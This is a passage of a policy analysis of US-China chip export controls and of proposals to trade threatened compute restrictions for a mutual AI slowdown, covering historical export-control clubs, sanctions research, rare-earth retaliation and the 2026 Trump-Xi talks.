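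CoCom's overall effect is also uncertain. A panel of the US National Academies reported in 1987 that the Soviet Union obtained Western technology through espionage, illegal diversion and legal purchases, and that export controls could do little about the espionage. It estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. Soviet computing stayed years behind, and from the late 1960s the country's main line of large computers copied IBM's. But central planning also held Soviet industry back, so it is unclear how much of the lag was due to the controls.

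The Soviet Union also traded little with the West, so cutting it off cost less than cutting off China would now. CoCom's members dissolved the group in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### When a club grows and when it only delays

| Club | Limit on members | What the main outsiders could gain by joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Phase-out for all, later for poorer countries | Trade, money and technical help | Universal membership and a steep fall in use |
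| Nuclear suppliers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No weapons, except for five countries | Peaceful nuclear technology | Few nuclear states, but some determined ones got through |
| CoCom | None | Nothing, since they could not join | Probably some delay |
| US-led chip controls, December 2026 | None | Nothing, since China has no offer to join | Chinese models about seven months behind |

Today's chip controls most closely resemble CoCom. O'Keefe suggests that his coalition might at first look like a new CoCom, with procedures to restrain its more powerful members. Unlike CoCom, it would also place limits on its own members and give outsiders a way to join. The ozone and nuclear clubs did both, and their membership grew far beyond the founders.

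Allowing countries to join was not enough to bring in those that could supply themselves or badly wanted what was forbidden. China and India could make their own CFCs and joined the ozone treaty once rich countries agreed to pay. Pakistan wanted the bomb more than it wanted reactors, so access to peaceful nuclear technology could not persuade it to give up the bomb. China now has a growing chip industry and may strongly want the most advanced AI, so it could be harder to bring in than any of these countries was.

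Delay can still help if the members use the time. The nuclear suppliers had decades, and they took 16 years to adopt a rule that only one of them had opposed. The ozone treaty spread much faster, but China still joined four years after the first countries signed. The AI Futures Project estimates that if a coalition slowed its own AI development, China would catch up in about one year.

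## What could bring China into an agreement, and how it can retaliate

A slowdown lasting much more than a year would need China's agreement, and most of the plans say little about how to get it. In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed that the United States threaten China and then trade the threat away.

### Trading a threat for a slowdown

If the United States passed a law slowing its AI development and China agreed to slow down equally from where both countries are now, China would stay several months behind for as long as the deal lasted. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to permanent second place. China loses little by refusing at present, because a slowdown in the United States alone would give Chinese developers time to catch up. The United States therefore has to be ready to throttle China's AI development if China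 refuses, and use that threat to get a deal that slows both countries.

The threat makes refusal worse for China but does not remove its objection to second place. To remove that objection, the deal would need to set the same ceiling for both countries instead of slowing them equally. Chinese developers could then catch up with American ones before both had to stop, so the United States would have to give up its lead.

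To press China into an agreement, the United States could restrict either ordinary trade or the supply of computing power. It tried tariffs in 2025, China retaliated, and the two sides reached a truce. Restricting computing power is better suited to this because it also slows the AI development that worries Washington. Even if the threat failed to produce a deal, carrying it out would prolong the American lead. The coalition could refuse licences for chips, end Chinese rentals in foreign data centres, and withhold parts and engineers from Chinese chip factories.

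If China slowed down, it would avoid the throttling, and the United States would slow down too. Beijing might value the American slowdown more, especially if it expected American AI research to speed up. If China refused, the coalition would cut the supply of chips and let its own companies continue as slowly as their lead allowed. MIRI's draft agreement also allows force as a last resort.

The threat is new in Goldstein and Salib's work. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) called collaboration the rational American response to China's progress. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory.

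### When Beijing would do better to agree

Refusing costs Beijing something only if Washington then carries out its threat. Agreeing costs it the slowdown, and Washington might throttle it anyway. Let D be the damage throttling would do, p the chance Beijing gives to being throttled if it refuses, and q the chance if it agrees. Let c be the cost of slowing down, minus whatever Beijing gains from an American slowdown and a lower risk of losing control of AI. On average, refusing costs pD and agreeing costs c + qD, so Beijing does better to agree if

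c < (p − q) × D.

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | p | q | D | (p − q) × D | c | Better choice for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing believes the threat and the promise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | Agree |
| Existing controls have already done half the damage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | Refuse |
| Beijing doubts the promise | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
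| Beijing doubts the threat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
| Half the damage done, but Beijing fears uncontrolled AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | Agree |

A harsher threat raises D, but it may also raise q if Beijing concludes that Washington wants to hold China back no matter what China does. If Beijing fears uncontrolled AI, c is lower, and even a weak threat may be enough to bring China into an agreement.

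### What is left to threaten

In the earlier illustration of a year's chip supply, stopping all new chips and ending all rentals left Chinese developers with about 39% less compute than they would have had under no new restrictions. A forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points to a similar share. The institute expected rented foreign data centres to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

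The November rule already targets both. If it works, Washington will have carried out much of the threat without asking for anything in return.

Washington still has some leverage. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Chinese companies can still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States and use foreign compute for content recommendation. Washington could also restrict the servicing of chipmaking tools. The softened version of the MATCH Act suits a bargain better than the original because officials could grant or refuse servicing permissions as talks went on, whereas a complete ban would leave them with nothing more to threaten on servicing.

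Controls already in force can still be useful in a negotiation, because Washington can offer to lift them. But Beijing has more reason to doubt that offer than a promise not to impose new controls. An American president can keep that promise by doing nothing, while lifting a control means overruling the officials and members of Congress who wanted it.

### Why each side would doubt the other

Beijing has heard conflicting accounts of what the chip controls are for. Jake Sullivan, who oversaw them as President Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". The second Trump administration has repeatedly negotiated over them. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (October 2025) described them as changing from a narrow security tool into a broader instrument of trade policy. Under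 Sullivan's approach, the controls would stay in place whatever China did about AI, while under Trump's, Beijing may think it can get them lifted by supplying magnets or buying soybeans, which would be easier than limiting its AI development.

President Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older American chips, and that he wouldn't mind if it got none, according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026). Congress may soon limit what he can offer by passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips whatever Beijing agreed to.

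Beijing also has reason to doubt that Trump would carry out a threat. In November he lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who favours selling advanced chips to China and had resigned as chief executive over the Megaspeed scandal. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted by The Straits Times, called this a "huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China. *Chips and Soybeans*, ChinaFile's collection of expert comments on the trade talks, also includes a warning that the repeated 90-day tariff pauses were losing their credibility as leverage.

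Washington doubts China at least as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low, and recommends a targeted dialogue alongside maximum pressure. Scher and colleagues expect the same distrust and rely on verification to make up for it, so that each government acts on what inspectors find instead of what the other says.

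But even with inspections, the two sides' concessions would not be equally easy to take back. Once Chinese developers have imported chips, they can keep using them whether or not Beijing keeps its word, and they can restart a paused training run within days. A coalition could reduce this risk by first offering rented compute, which it can withdraw, and selling chips only after a year or two of clean inspections. Beijing would then face the reverse problem, because its developers would have slowed down in return for access that Washington could cut off.

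### What easing the controls would cost

Easing the controls would shorten the lead that allows for a slowdown. In the chip-supply illustration, the compute gap after a year was 12.4x with the tightest controls and 7.6x with no new controls. At the tenfold yearly progress assumed earlier, giving up all the extra controls would shorten the lead by about two and a half months.

That is a small loss if the deal lasts several years, but a large one if it collapses after six months. A coalition could limit the loss by tying China's chip supply to its own. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that export policy should maintain a fixed compute advantage instead of the largest possible one, and match the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself. At a fixed ratio of eight to one, for example, a coalition with 57 million H100-equivalents could let China have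 about 7.1 million, or 2.5 million more than under the tightest controls.

Under a permanent ratio, China would have more compute every year but never close the gap, which is close to the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. The two ideas are more compatible if the ratio is temporary and falls as inspections succeed, or if a shared ceiling on AI systems makes the extra compute less important.

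### How often economic pressure changes policy

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), the best-known survey of economic sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, supports modest hopes for sanctions. It counts 70 of 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000, or 34%, as at least partly successful. The success rate depends on what the sanctions demanded.

| Aim of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Rate |
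|---|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| A change of government, or democracy | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |

Limits on frontier AI would be a major change for China, which suggests a success rate of about 30%. That may be too high. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the survey and accepted only five. In 18 of the others, he thought that force or the threat of force had decided the outcome.

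However, lists of imposed sanctions leave out threats that succeeded without being carried out. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued in 2003 that many of the successes happen before sanctions are imposed. His finding supports Goldstein and Salib's sequence, in which the threat comes first, over Washington's habit of imposing controls and negotiating afterwards.

Drezner found in earlier work that governments concede less when they expect future conflict with the country pressing them, because a concession now weakens them in the next dispute. China and the United States fit that description well. Most targets of sanctions were also far smaller than the countries punishing them, so historical success rates probably overstate how well pressure could work on China. Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, argues that American trade restrictions since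 2018 have done little to change China's course while costing American companies and consumers a good deal.

Success rates for changing policy do not measure everything that chip controls are meant to do, though. Unlike a tariff, a chip control that fails to change Beijing's policy can still partly succeed by leaving Chinese developers with fewer chips. A study of sanctions by CNAS (2026) covers technology denial in its own chapter, separate from embargoes.

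### What Beijing says about slowing down

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. That looked less strange two months later, when Washington restricted remote access to data centres, one of the measures Amodei had asked for, although the Megaspeed scandal strongly influenced the timing.

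The state-run Global Times had three Chinese researchers explain the objection. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its access to chips and openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that a company whose technology supposedly determines national security and the future of civilisation is no longer an ordinary company but "strategic infrastructure".

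A state newspaper chose these views, so they are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what Chinese researchers think. Still, Xiang objects to unequal terms, which supports Goldstein and Salib's reading of what China would refuse. A deal that limited both countries and eased the controls would address that objection, but Amodei's plan would not, because it keeps the controls.

When President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But neither he nor any other Chinese leader has publicly offered to slow down. China has spent the year catching up, building its own governance body and betting on open-source models, according to Hajdari's *As the West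 mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

Beijing may have less to lose from a limit on the most advanced AI systems than talk of a race suggests. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and care more about putting AI to use. If he is right, Beijing would give up fairly little under a ban on AGI that left ordinary AI alone. But throttling China's chip supply would hurt that effort to use AI, because the models China wants in its factories and hospitals run on chips. Some Chinese companies do aim for AGI, and Beijing could adopt that goal too if it came to see AGI as decisive.

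Some of the distrust goes back to the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who had discussed AI with party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing writes that he once mentioned how long Washington and Moscow had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### The 2026 talks

The talks built on a narrow precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Xi and Trump have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

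Before the September meeting, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged the two governments to explore pacing, define urgent safety concerns and share research. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to set up a safety channel, but both rebuffed the calls for a slowdown, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

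After the hour-long Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions only human control in general, and Bessent described no way to check compliance.

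Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In public, Xi now speaks more warmly about coordination than Trump does. Xi risks little by doing so while Washington isn't offering a slowdown, and his words would mean more if an American president accepted a limit and asked him to match it.

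### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

China controls its own chokepoint, rare earths. These are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory equipment. China refines most of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets.

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and in May Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week. In talks that May and June, Chinese negotiators linked mineral exports to recent American controls, including the one on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to an August analysis by the risk consultancy RANE (2025). They also demanded looser controls on chip-design software and high-bandwidth memory. By the end of July Washington had conceded on the H20 and the software, but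 not on memory.

The second round came on 9 October, ten days after the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List to subsidiaries. Beijing added five more rare earths to its export control list. It also announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and China would have reviewed requests connected with advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month, each side suspended its newest measures for a year, but China kept its April licence requirements.

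The truce now runs to 10 January 2027. It rests on an unwritten bargain in which, as Stan describes it, Washington holds off on new technology controls while China keeps minerals flowing. Neither side is satisfied. American officials said in September that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and breaking the leaders' consensus, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

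Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of an export ban expire. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and after the Busan meeting it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which goes into some kinds of chips. But on 24 November the commerce ministry extended the suspension to January.

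Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was waiting patiently while different American agencies worked out what they wanted, and still had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a fight before the party congress in 2027. He could abandon that restraint afterwards, or sooner if enforcement of the November rule hurts Chinese companies badly.

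### Refusing American chips

Beijing can also weaken a threat to withhold chips by limiting how many its companies buy. When Washington announced the H200 sales in December 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment interpreted the signals as a plan to keep customers using Huawei and let foreign chips fill only the gaps that Chinese companies could not.

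Chinese companies wanted far more than that. AI Frontiers cites reports that they ordered over two million H200s, which together have nearly twice the computing power of all the AI chips Chinese factories will make this year. The reported orders would have roughly tripled the computing power China added in a year, as McGuire had warned the sales could. Only a small fraction of those chips had arrived by November.

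Beijing is only partly responsible for the difference. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, blamed requirements on both sides, but also reported that Chinese companies had followed Beijing's guidance to hold back. In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind.

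Limiting purchases protects Beijing from a future cut-off and guarantees Huawei customers. It also partly serves the coalition's aim, because Chinese developers have less compute while Chinese factories can't replace the missing chips. A government that believed AI would soon decide which country was strongest would probably have let its companies buy the two million chips. The limits therefore support Chan's view that Beijing is not racing to AGI, though Beijing may have expected smuggling and rentals to fill the gap.

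### Pressure on one ally at a time

China can also put pressure on the coalition's smaller members. In 2010, it cut off rare-earth shipments to Japan for about two months during a dispute over a fishing boat's collision with Japanese patrol ships. In October 2025, days after the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia, Beijing blocked exports from the company's main Chinese plant. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that go into nearly every car, and within weeks European and Japanese carmakers were warning of production stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November, after talks with Beijing.

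The Netherlands could face the same pressure over ASML, and Germany over Zeiss. Beijing would not have to punish every supplier, because a control that several countries share can fail if one withdraws. But threats can push US allies closer to Washington. Japan responded to the 2010 embargo by funding mines and refineries outside China, and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

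### How far retaliation cancels the chip advantage

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports, which would make Washington less willing to carry out its threats and so lower p in the formula. The restrictions would not directly change the compute gap. If Beijing stopped all magnet exports, the chips in American data centres would keep running and Chinese developers would have no more chips than before.

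China's retaliation has so far worked best against new measures. Washington reversed or suspended its restrictions on the H20, chip-design software and subsidiaries within months of adopting them, but the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and tools have stayed in force through every round of talks. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Trump got the Busan truce without offering chips, then approved the H200 six weeks later for nothing visible in return. This record is awkward for Goldstein and Salib, because the throttling they would threaten is a new measure. The November 2026 rule is the first large test since Busan, and it has stayed in force through its first weeks.

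China's retaliation would also take effect faster than the coalition's restrictions. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, whereas a shortage of chips takes months to slow an AI developer and a shortage of chipmaking tools takes years. In a standoff, the United States would therefore suffer economic harm first. Japan's experience suggests that new mines and refineries can reduce dependence on China, but they take years to build. American industry would still need Chinese magnets throughout an AI slowdown lasting about a year.

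A coalition could prepare by stockpiling magnets and gallium before making any threat, though Beijing would notice and might restrict sales early. It could also limit its demands to what would help prevent a catastrophe, since a government is more likely to accept a few months of magnet shortages for that than to win a trade dispute. If Beijing believed this, its threat to withhold minerals would deter Washington less.

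### Trust and leverage

Critics think the controls have already made a deal less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy shifted in 2021 and 2022 from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to slowing China in particular. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration offered to lift the controls in exchange for a mutual slowdown. In the critics' view, Beijing has come to see American talk of AI safety as cover for containment, and another threat would confirm that belief. It would also strengthen officials who want self-sufficiency whatever the consequences and weaken those who might argue for talks.

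Goldstein and Salib reply that goodwill gives China no reason to stop when it could catch up. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties without trusting each other, because each had weapons the other wanted limited and could count many of the other's weapons by satellite. Supporters of pressure can also point out that China agreed to the AI safety channel while the controls were in force, so the controls have not made talks impossible, though agreeing to talk requires very little of either side.

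The critics are right about the record, and Goldstein and Salib are right about the incentives. The formula shows why a deal needs both leverage and trust. Leverage raises p and D, but without some trust q rises too and cancels the gain. Washington could lower q by stating beforehand which controls it would lift and in return for what, and by keeping those controls out of bargains over magnets and soybeans. It could lower q further by binding its own companies first, which would give Beijing evidence that the aim was to limit AI. So far Washington has done neither. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with decisions on import duties and the tariff truce still pending.
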